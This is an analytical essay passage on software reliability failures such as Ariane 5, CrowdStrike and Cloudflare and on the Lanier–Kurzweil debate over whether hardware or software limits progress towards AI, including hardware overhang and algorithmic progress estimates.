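The standard does not claim that these activities produce a particular failure rate. It gives no guidance on predictions from development data because, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Johnson and Butler of NASA report in *Design for Validation* that Britain's aviation regulator certified the Airbus A320 while acknowledging that it could not fully verify the software.

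Airliners' good safety record is some evidence that the approach works, but it doesn't show how much of that safety comes from the standard rather than from pilots, backup systems and experience with earlier designs. Such evidence also accumulates slowly. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year with the same software, they would need a century to complete the 3 billion failure-free hours in the table. In practice, their makers would have changed the software many times by then.

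### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Another way to reach extreme reliability would be to combine several programs that are each only fairly reliable. Separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and a voter compares their outputs and selects the majority answer. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. It is meant to protect against design faults, as spare parts protect against hardware failures.

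If the versions fail independently, the system is far more reliable than any one of them. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million runs. The chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 in a trillion. If the program runs once a second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about 1 in 100 million, which is too low for engineers to show by testing the system directly. If the failures are not independent, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

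Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran each version on the same million test cases.

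The programs were individually very good, failing on average on about 700 of the million cases. At that average rate, independent failures would have produced at most about 170 cases on which two or more of the 27 versions failed together, but there were 1,255. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result.

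People who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because they share training and habits. Littlewood and Strigini give a second reason that programs fail together: some inputs are harder than others, even for teams with nothing in common. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, each version has a 70% chance of failing on a hard input, and no version ever fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs, the same as the average in the experiment. Two versions fail together on about one input in 2,000, a thousand times more often than the one in 2 million expected if their failures were independent.

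In general, if θ is the chance that a version fails on a particular input and p is the average of θ over all inputs, the chance that two versions both fail is p² + Var(θ). The variance term measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unrealistic for most problems.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded from several such studies that extra versions do improve reliability, but by much less than they would if the versions failed independently. This matters most to anyone who multiplies small probabilities to claim an even smaller one.

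A good test result would not justify the multiplication either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a year's test would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who concluded from this that the failures were independent would calculate a rate of about one joint failure in 33 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

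The other main objection to this method was the cost of the extra versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification. Researchers still need to measure whether those versions fail together, particularly if the same model wrote them all.

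### One fault in many identical copies

Most systems run identical copies of one program, so a single design fault can stop every copy at once. This happened on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996.

The rocket carried two identical units that measured its position and movement, one in use and one as a backup. Their software came from the earlier Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to the rocket's sideways motion from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value had always been small enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained sideways speed faster, so the value became too large. Programmers had protected some similar conversions against values that were too large, but not this one.

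The designers had mainly worried about random hardware failures, where the right response is to shut down the faulty unit and switch to the other. But both units ran the same program on the same flight. The backup shut down first, and the main unit followed about one data cycle later, according to BTW Media. The rocket's computer then treated diagnostic information from the main unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at about 3,700 metres, and broke up, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

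The routine had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it running because Ariane 4 had needed it. They also left Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification and tested the complete control system with simulated outputs instead of the real units. Ariane 4's successful flights gave them good evidence about this software, but only for the inputs Ariane 4 produced.

Many more identical copies failed on 19 July 2024. The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that looks for attacks on customers' computers. On Windows it runs inside the core of the operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. The company regularly sent out small files specifying what Falcon should look for, and one of them triggered an existing fault in the program.

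CrowdStrike traced the fault to a new kind of detection rule that had 21 fields, while the code that read the rules supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months, because the rules in use accepted anything in the last field. The July file contained a rule that checked that field, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist and crashed Windows. A separate checking program should have rejected the file, but it assumed that there would be 21 values.

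CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals and banks were among those hit. Many of the affected computers crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

The simple formula for testing also doesn't account for a change that reaches every machine at once. Together, 8.5 million computers run for 3 billion hours in about 15 days. If Falcon had run on all of them for that long without crashing, the formula would seem to support a claim of less than one crash in a billion hours. That claim would not have applied on 19 July, because the new file changed the inputs on every machine at the same time. Separate machines provide separate evidence about parts that wear out, but much less about a fault that all of them share and none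 has yet triggered.

Sending a change to a few machines first makes such a fault easier to contain. CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages after the failure. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, the failure would have affected about 85,000 machines.

A similar failure occurred on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, an internet company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, which caused duplicate entries in a file that its software used to detect bots. The duplicates made the file exceed a fixed limit in the program. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes and sent it across its whole network. The program failed on one machine after another, and many websites were unavailable for hours.

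## Lanier, Kurzweil and forecasts from Moore's law, 1988 to 2001

While engineers were working out how to measure software failures, other people were forecasting machine intelligence from the price of computation, which was much easier to measure and had fallen for decades. Anyone who could estimate how much computation a human brain does could extend the trend to predict the year a machine of the same power would become affordable.

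### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the best-known estimates. He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is fairly simple and robot builders had written programs that did similar work. As Moravec explained in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Doing the retina's job therefore takes

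1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had estimated a tenth of that. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons, and later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

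Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second assumes very efficient software. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was counting what very efficient programs would need to do the same work as groups of about a thousand neurons. Such programs existed for parts of vision, but nobody had written them for most of what the brain does.

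Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position. A general-purpose computer would therefore have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power, an efficiency of one-third would have seemed just as plausible.

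Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS. An AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, so it needed 200,000 times more, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if computing power doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was then doing, and until about 2033 if it doubled every two years. He predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Because growth is exponential, even if the true figure for the brain were a thousand times higher, the date would be only ten years later with yearly doubling.

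He was also right, or nearly right, about the hardware. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,599 graphics card that it rated at about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

Moravec's thesis adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he said would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec replied that AI had made so little progress between 1960 and 1990 because its computers had about the power of an insect's brain. General computing power grew 100,000-fold in those decades, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, because funding was tight and growing numbers of researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Once that power began doubling every year after 1990, programs started to recognise speech and robots drove across the country.

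He noticed that the programs changed as well. In the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, good programs for reading printed text relied on rules that programmers had written for the shapes of letters. Past 100 MIPS, new programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. This was his most important observation for the dispute with the software sceptics, because it explained how faster hardware could improve software. People could let the machine find details they would otherwise have had to write by hand.

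*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) described the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power". Grace (2015) found that hardware prices in 2015 were within about a factor of three of Moravec's trend. By her calculation, an hour of computing equal to a human brain's had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009 and cost a thirtieth as much by 2015. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computation was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so either the brain does more computation than he thought or software had lagged behind hardware.

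### Forecasts that allowed for slower software

Some forecasters expected software to lag behind hardware. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which machines more intelligent than people take over technical progress and people can no longer predict what will happen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he based his forecast "largely" on the steady improvement of hardware and said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

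Vinge thought it would be foolish to expect human-level intelligence before hardware as powerful as the brain existed. He also expected many false starts in writing the software, so intelligent machines would probably arrive only when hardware was well beyond the brain's power. Such a delay does not obviously make the machines safer. Suppose a computer with the power of one brain becomes affordable in 2020 but the software takes until 2030. If the price of computing halves every year in between, the money that would have run one copy of the program in 2020 will run about a thousand in 2030. Later writers called this surplus a hardware overhang.

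Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Individual neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, which could leave the machines of 1993 short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he expected hardware growth to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Being unable to automate chip design is also a software limit, but one that holds back hardware. Computers would become very powerful, but none would ever "wake up".

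The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the hardware forecast famous in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 20 million billion calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, a gap that annual doubling of computing power would close in less than eight years. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy this much computing within about twenty years, but acknowledged that whether anyone would have the software was more controversial.

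### Joy's warning

Kurzweil's forecast alarmed Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and the main author of a widely used version of the Unix operating system. Joy had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010, but then he learned of rapid progress in making electronic switches from single molecules. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) concluded that by 2030 people could probably mass-produce computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That figure follows from Moore's law in its loose sense, since doubling every 18 months for 30 years gives 20 doublings, or a factor of about a million. In an October 1999 talk, printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) had given the year as 2029.

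Joy thought that this much computing power would be enough to build the robots that Moravec and Kurzweil described. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) mainly because they could produce machines or organisms that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, these could spread out of control, and a small group might be able to make them without rare materials or a large factory. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States had given up developing biological weapons.

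He had spent 20 years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted, and said they were "not nearly there yet". Because software and hardware were so fragile, he had long thought intelligent machines were very far off. When he came to believe that the computing power would arrive anyway, the same fragility made him worry more. His struggles with unreliable systems suggested to him that people overestimate their design abilities, so a future full of powerful machines would probably go worse than its enthusiasts imagined.

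Joy worked on making software more reliable, which he had always believed would make the world safer. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite, and that he could now imagine such a day. But he says little in his article about how the software for an intelligent robot would come to exist. He moves from human-level computing power to the robot in a few sentences, and Lanier attacked this step.

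### Lanier's objections

Later in 2000, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published his manifesto on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate. He called his opponents "cybernetic totalists" and accused them of several philosophical mistakes, such as treating people as nothing more than patterns of information. But he asked readers to judge his argument about software separately. He thought people who predicted a machine takeover had confused ideal computers with real ones.

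Lanier pointed out that somebody would have to write the program that started machines improving themselves, and that people had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to. He called it the Great Shame of computer science that programmers did not write much better software as computers got much faster. His example was Unix, which he had hated in the 1970s and which investors in 2000 were celebrating under the name of Linux. If anything, he saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs grew until they used up every improvement in the machine. He admitted that he was being a little unfair, because speech recognition and translation had improved. This concession was larger than he made it sound, since speech recognition programs had begun to learn from examples, as Moravec had described. Lanier gave no measure of software quality over time, so his claim of a Great Shame rests on his judgement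 as an experienced programmer.

He argued that faster processors might not help because the problems given to computers grow too, and the work often grows faster than the problem. If a program compares every record with every other, ten times as many records means about 100 times as many comparisons, so a computer 100 times faster can handle only about ten times as many records in the same time. If the work doubles with each added item, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items.

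Lanier illustrated this with his laptops. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index his files for searching, while his much faster new one had to run overnight. He partly blamed disks, whose capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read them. The example shows that faster hardware does not always shorten the user's wait, but it doesn't show that his software had got worse, because the new laptop was indexing far more files. Processors following his version of Moore's law would have become about 100 times faster in that decade. If the processor limited the indexing speed and overnight meant ten hours, the new laptop was doing about a thousand times as much work as the old one.

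Lanier's most general complaint was that software is brittle: it "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". This resembles Parnas's argument that a tiny change of input can completely change what a program does, but Lanier was more interested in the effect over decades. Because programs fit together only if they match exactly, people keep old code that others depend on and build around it. As a system grows, this legacy code makes up more of it, and more effort goes into small incompatibilities between parts that different people wrote for different purposes. He expected biotechnology to have the same problem, with each laboratory's database designed as if the rest of the world would conform to it.

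Lanier thought Moore's law made this worse by hurrying programmers. Companies wanted new versions quickly to take advantage of each generation of chips, and planning ahead to help future programmers was slow and expensive, so each programmer took shortcuts that left the next one with a more brittle system. He thought this might happen even if the programmers were not human. Because the argument is about incentives, it also applies to an AI that writes code under the same deadlines, unless its work is cheap enough to make careful planning affordable.

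Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to avoid the problem by waiting for one fast-changing part of a system to transform the rest. For instance, a neural network running on Linux might grow large enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every known example, a layer that can change fast can't change very much. Germs quickly become resistant to drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can write a small web program in an afternoon, but it will look much like other small web programs. He offered this as a possible trade-off, not a law. Human culture seems to be an exception, since it has changed quickly and enormously, from stone tools to computers, while human genes have changed little.

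In the essay's best-known line, Lanier jokes that just as a race of superintelligent robots is about to consume humanity, Windows will probably crash and save us, and the robots will linger, begging people to reboot them. He later made the point seriously, writing that the features of computers "which drive us crazy today" are our best insurance for long-term survival. For the joke to come true, the robots would have to be competent enough to nearly win, all fail at about the same time, and be unable to restart without human help. In the CrowdStrike failure, many machines did fail together and need people to revive them, but a system that could defeat humanity might also be able to restart a computer.

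Lanier predicted that if Moore's law held for another 20 or 30 years and software stayed mediocre, looking after all the computers would occupy almost every living person, on "a planet of helpdesks". He joked that this would achieve the socialist dream of full employment. He was extending a trend in maintenance work, much as his opponents extended Moore's law. A quarter of a century later, computing power has grown enormously, but his prediction has not come true.

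Lanier was more worried that bad software would keep the benefits of new technology expensive. Biotechnology might allow people to live almost for ever, but if designing each treatment took huge amounts of unreliable programming, only the very rich could afford it, and they might eventually become something like a separate species. He also saw a second danger which, like the first, does not require computers to be intelligent. Poor software gave machines power over people who adapted to it, and he thought this was already happening when Americans borrowed money they did not need to improve the credit ratings that simple programs calculated for them.

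Behind all these arguments was a question that Lanier considered the most important for the future of mankind, if the forecasts had any credibility. Is software unwieldy only because of human error, "or is the difficulty intrinsic to the nature of software itself"? A better programmer, perhaps a machine, could remove a difficulty caused by human error, but even a superintelligent programmer would run into an intrinsic one. Lanier leaned towards the view that the difficulty is intrinsic, but he called his support for it metaphorical. He compared species to programs and suggested that evolution is slow because it has to search a vast number of possible changes for the few that work. Brooks had already made a similar distinction between accidental and essential difficulties, but he was describing the work of human programmers and did not ask what a machine could do.

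### Dyson, Dennett and the postscript

Edge invited replies, and the historian George Dyson reversed the argument in his, which McCarty (2000) reproduced in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. Early computers ran dependable programs on unreliable machines, and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Dyson thought that bad code on good hardware was no different from good code on bad hardware. In his view, crashing systems and ancient subroutines were the primordial soup from which digital life would evolve, because they forced engineers to find methods that tolerate errors, as living cells do.

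The two cases are less alike than Dyson suggested. Von Neumann's method sends the same calculation through many components and takes the majority result, which works if the components fail largely independently. But copies of one faulty program fail on the same inputs. Dyson's claim that a system can contain many errors and still work is better supported, since people see this every day in the large programs they use.

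The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible, or possible and therefore dangerous. He suggested a charitable reading that combined the two, in which the totalists were wrong but people who took them seriously would create something else that was evil. That reading fits most of the manifesto, since Lanier expected the robots to fail and the credit-rating programs to go on shaping people's lives. Elsewhere in the exchange Dennett was less charitable, telling Lanier to "Grow up and do some real criticism", according to Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*. He did not side with Kurzweil either, and in the same reply dismissed the hope of soon achieving immortality through cell repair as a technocratic fantasy.

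Lanier and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta that autumn. Kurzweil showed graph after graph of exponential progress leading to the singularity. Lanier (2000) replied in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* that although computers were getting bigger and faster, it did not follow that computer science was also improving exponentially.

He also suspected Kurzweil of choosing points that fitted the curve. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Moon landings, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was ending. Someone in the 1960s could have plotted the American Revolution, the end of slavery, votes for women and the civil rights movement, and forecast a moral singularity for about 1969. Even real exponential trends run into limits. Lanier imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" that saw dinosaurs growing larger and predicted that their descendants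 would soon touch the Moon. In 1966 *Time* magazine forecast from rising productivity that nobody in America would need to work by 2000. Productivity kept rising, but population growth, inequality and old habits absorbed much of the effect.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered that computing differs from the examples because cheaper computation is always an advantage, whereas being larger is sometimes a disadvantage for an animal. People therefore keep looking for ways to make computation cheaper. Each technology reaches its limits, and then another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He also denied having chosen his data points selectively. He said that adding more machines to the graphs made the trend clearer, and that nobody could name a calculating device from 1901 that offered better value for money than one from 2001.

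Kurzweil thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", in which people absorbed in today's difficulties fail to see how quickly the whole field is moving. He wrote that biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that they could finish in 15 years. At a constant speed they would have needed 10,000 years. If the speed doubled every year, they would finish in the 14th year, when the sum 1 + 2 + 4 and so on passes 10,000. A working draft of the genome appeared in 2000.

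This is a good reply to anyone who assumes progress will continue at its present rate. But biochemists knew how many letters they had read and how many remained. Nobody had a comparable count for the software of intelligence, and as Lanier had said, a curve for processor speed does not provide one.

On everyday software, Kurzweil invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a 15-year-old computer. He argued that programs responded slowly because users kept asking for more functions, and that faster machines would soon have removed the delays if users had been willing to keep the old functions. This argument answers the complaint about speed rather well and also explains the indexing program. It is less convincing about crashes, since few users would knowingly have chosen them.

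### Automated landings

Lanier had written that it was essentially impossible to make computers carry out complex tasks reliably, without crashes or security breaches. Kurzweil cited as counterexamples the software that monitors patients in intensive care and the software that lands aircraft. He knew of no plane crash that automated landing software had caused, whereas human pilots had caused some.

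Later accidents complicate the claim without quite refuting it. On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam at almost 2,000 feet when a faulty instrument gave its height as 8 feet below the ground. The automatic throttle's landing logic used this impossible height and reduced the engines to idle, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The pilots were not making a fully automatic landing. They noticed the loss of speed too late to recover, and nine of the 135 people on board died. The Dutch Safety Board faulted the crew's monitoring of the approach as well as the equipment.

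On 3 November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was landing automatically at Munich when an aircraft taking off ahead of it disturbed the radio signal that marks the centre of the runway. The 777 followed the distorted signal and ran off onto the grass. Nobody died. In both cases the software did roughly what its designers had specified, but the specification did not account for a false input. Software unrelated to landing also acted on data from a single faulty sensor in each of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which together killed 346 people.

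Automated landing still has an excellent record, so Kurzweil was right that complex software does not have to break down often. But he answered only part of Lanier's claim, which was that software could not be both reliable and easy to modify, and that people could come close to having both "only at great expense". Aircraft software fits that description, because its makers test it for years and change it reluctantly.

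### Twenty years at Kurzweil's rates

Kurzweil thought software was improving more slowly than hardware. From his 40 years of programming, he estimated that software developers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power available for a given price doubled about every year. Both grow exponentially, but at those rates productivity would double in six years while computing power for the same price would grow roughly 64-fold.

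| Years | Hardware, doubling every year | Software productivity, doubling every six years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 times | 3 times |
| 20 | 1 million times | 10 times |
| 30 | 1 billion times | 32 times |

The six-year figure roughly agrees with Kurzweil's example. Three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. If a few months means three, productivity rose about 14-fold, compared with 18-fold at his rate. The figure is also compatible with Brooks's claim that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade, because at Kurzweil's rate all developments together would bring only a threefold gain in that time. But one company's experience is weak evidence for a general trend, and Kurzweil was measuring how much software people could produce, not how often it failed.

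The rates are hard to reconcile with his own forecast. He expected hardware equal to the brain for $1,000 by 2020 and the software by about 2030. At these rates, programmers would be less than 30 times as productive in 2030 as in 2001. If the software for human-level intelligence took a thousand times more work than a team could manage in 2001, programmers would need about 60 years to become productive enough to write it. So his date for the software made sense only if people did not have to write most of it.

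Kurzweil had one example of much faster improvement in software. In 1985, a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 and required a pause after each word. In 2001, a program that recognized 100,000 words and continuous speech cost $50. The number of words per dollar had grown 10,000-fold in 16 years, doubling about every 14 months, almost as fast as hardware. Words per dollar is a crude measure, and part of the fall in price probably came from selling more copies. But speech recognition programs learned from recordings and could make direct use of faster computers.

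### Growing complexity instead of writing it

Kurzweil's main answer was that people could copy the software of intelligence from the brain. Researchers were already modelling its parts in detail. One of them, Lloyd Watts, had built working models of more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and a speech recognition system that used them could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of all of the brain's several hundred regions within 30 years. He also used the brain to answer Lanier's point about problems that grow too fast for processors to keep up. The brain's connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet it recognises a face in real time, so he argued that some practical method must exist.

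The brain proves that a method exists, but not that anyone will find it by a particular date. Models of a dozen regions out of several hundred were an early stage, and the regions that handle hearing may be easier to understand than those involved in planning. The language models of the 2020s learned mostly from text and drew little on detailed models of brain regions.

Kurzweil's second route came from his work on pattern recognition, and it turned out to be closer to what happened. Programmers in that field set up a neural network or a similar system that adjusted itself to examples, rather than spelling out every rule. The system could then behave in complex ways its designers had not predicted. Kurzweil argued that this added complexity without the brittleness of programs built from explicit logical rules.

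Kurzweil cited the human genome as proof that a small design can produce a complex result. He calculated that, without its repetitions, the genome contains about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections. The genes specify a process that starts partly at random and organises itself as the person encounters the world.

The comparison between the genome and Microsoft Word shows that the initial program for an intelligent machine could be fairly short. It doesn't show that such a program is easy to find, and evolution took billions of years to produce the genome. A short program also isn't necessarily dependable. Lanier might have cited Word as an example, since it was one of the programs he complained about.

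Kurzweil was right that learning would let people build systems far more complex than they could write by hand, which weakens Lanier's objection that nobody knew how to write the software for an intelligent machine. Kurzweil's claim about brittleness was more doubtful. A program that learns from examples does not rely on explicit rules that fail when they omit a case, but its designers usually cannot say what it has learned, so they have to test how it behaves when conditions differ from those in its examples.

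## Whether computing power or ideas limit AI progress, 2007 to 2026

Lanier and Kurzweil both thought that software was improving more slowly than hardware, but they disagreed about what would follow, as did later writers on the question. A long wait for the software could end progress towards intelligent machines, or it could make their eventual arrival more sudden.

### What happens if the software is late

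In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described a future in which nobody ever works out how to write the software. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, but wanted to plan for other possibilities.

In this future, which Vinge called the "Age of Failed Dreams", companies start ever larger software projects to use faster machines, and some fail so badly that the companies have to abandon them. Automation also makes single mistakes more damaging. Vinge's example was air traffic control, where human controllers occasionally cause a collision, but one programming mistake in a fully automated system might make twelve aircraft collide at once. Customers stop buying faster chips that they can't use, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though no physical limit prevents further progress. Data storage, which has a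 simple and regular structure, is among the last things to stop improving, so people end up with enormous databases and no software to exploit them.

His 1993 essay had also imagined hardware levelling off, but because engineers could not automate chip design. In the 2007 version, the cause is falling demand. So far demand has risen, as AI developers' spending on data centres shows.

Vinge thought humanity might be less likely to survive the century without the singularity, because the threats of nuclear war and environmental damage would remain.

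*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) drew a very different conclusion from slow progress in software. It examined the argument of Moravec, Vinge and others that once hardware as powerful as the brain was cheap, human-level AI would probably follow within about two decades. Critics such as Lanier had attacked this step from hardware to AI.

In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their conference talk, Sandberg took the objection seriously. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that people had to do one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten.

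Sandberg then considered how much computing power would be available when somebody first built a human-level AI. If hardware is the limit, that AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford, and they will have to wait for more chips before they can run many copies. If software is the limit, chips will have kept improving long after they were good enough. The developers could then use the surplus computing power, called the hardware overhang, to run many copies immediately, or faster or larger versions.

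Suppose the computing power to run one human-level AI costs $1 million a year in 2030, and the price halves every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, a company that can spend $10 million a year can run 10 copies. If the software isn't ready until 2040, the price will have halved five times, so the company can run 32 times as many copies, or 320, on the same budget.

The company might instead use the extra power for speed. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, pointed out that people can move software to faster hardware, whereas brains run at a fixed rate. An AI that ran 32 times as fast would do a year's work in less than 12 days.

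Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. He considered the sharp change more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AIs safe, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to cut corners. Someone who accepts Lanier's view of software therefore has less reason to worry about AI in the near future, but may have more reason to worry about its eventual arrival.

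The 32-fold surplus depends on three assumptions. Chip prices have to keep falling for ten years while nobody can build the AI, which would not happen in Vinge's scenario. The first working program also has to be reasonably efficient, because a version that needs 32 times as much computation as a good one would use up the whole surplus. Finally, the software has to arrive more or less at once. If it improves in small steps, people will run each slightly better program on the available machines and have some warning of the next.

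Recent AI has mostly improved gradually, and developers have trained their leading models with about as much computing power as they could afford. This makes the ten-year surplus of computing power that Shulman and Sandberg described unlikely. But training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies.

As soon as a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies of it. A common approximation is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), while running the model takes about two. Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 200 billion a day. If the chips worked equally efficiently afterwards, they could generate three times as many, or 600 billion a day. One copy writing 50 tokens a second produces about 4.3 million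 a day, so the company could run about 140,000 copies at once. The real number would be lower because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text.

Sandberg's argument also suggests that, if the overhang is what makes late software dangerous, people could reduce the danger by solving the software problem sooner or by slowing Moore's law. He doubted that anyone would want to slow Moore's law, and he thought that anyone who could easily speed up the software would already have done so. Speeding it up would also leave less time to prepare. In the example, a ten-year delay brings 32 times as many copies but also ten more years of research on how to control them, and it isn't possible to tell from the number of copies alone which matters more.

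### How much better methods have contributed

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. If last year's method needed 1,000 hours on a chip to train a model and this year's needs 500 hours on the same chip to train an equally good one, algorithms have become twice as efficient. Algorithmic progress concerns how well the finished program uses the machine, whereas Kurzweil had estimated the productivity of programmers.

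Katja Grace measured such progress in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered logical satisfiability problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (which includes tasks such as scheduling) and machine learning. The data were often noisy, but in these areas the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware. This is hard to reconcile with Lanier's complaint that software had failed to improve, although Grace measured speed and performance, and Lanier was also complaining about crashes.

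Grace also found that the improvements tended to be small and fairly smooth over the years, which is some evidence against Sandberg's picture of a long wait for one decisive insight. However, none of the six domains required general intelligence, so smooth progress in them doesn't guarantee smooth progress in others.

Anson Ho and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted equations relating a model's accuracy at predicting text to its size, amount of training data and date. If a newer model did better than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data, they credited the difference to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval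 of 5 to 14 months.

Compute was growing even faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The table uses the middle of that range.

| What grew | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, if prices halve every two years | 1.4 times | 6 times |
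| Efficiency of language model training, if needs halve every eight months | 2.8 times | 180 times |
| Compute for the largest training runs, at 4.5 times a year | 4.5 times | 1,800 times |

Moore's law, in its loose sense, explains only a small part of the growth in the last row. If chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, the remaining growth of about 3.2 times a year must come from other changes, such as buying more chips and running them for longer. A forecast based on chip prices alone would therefore have badly underestimated the compute used for AI.

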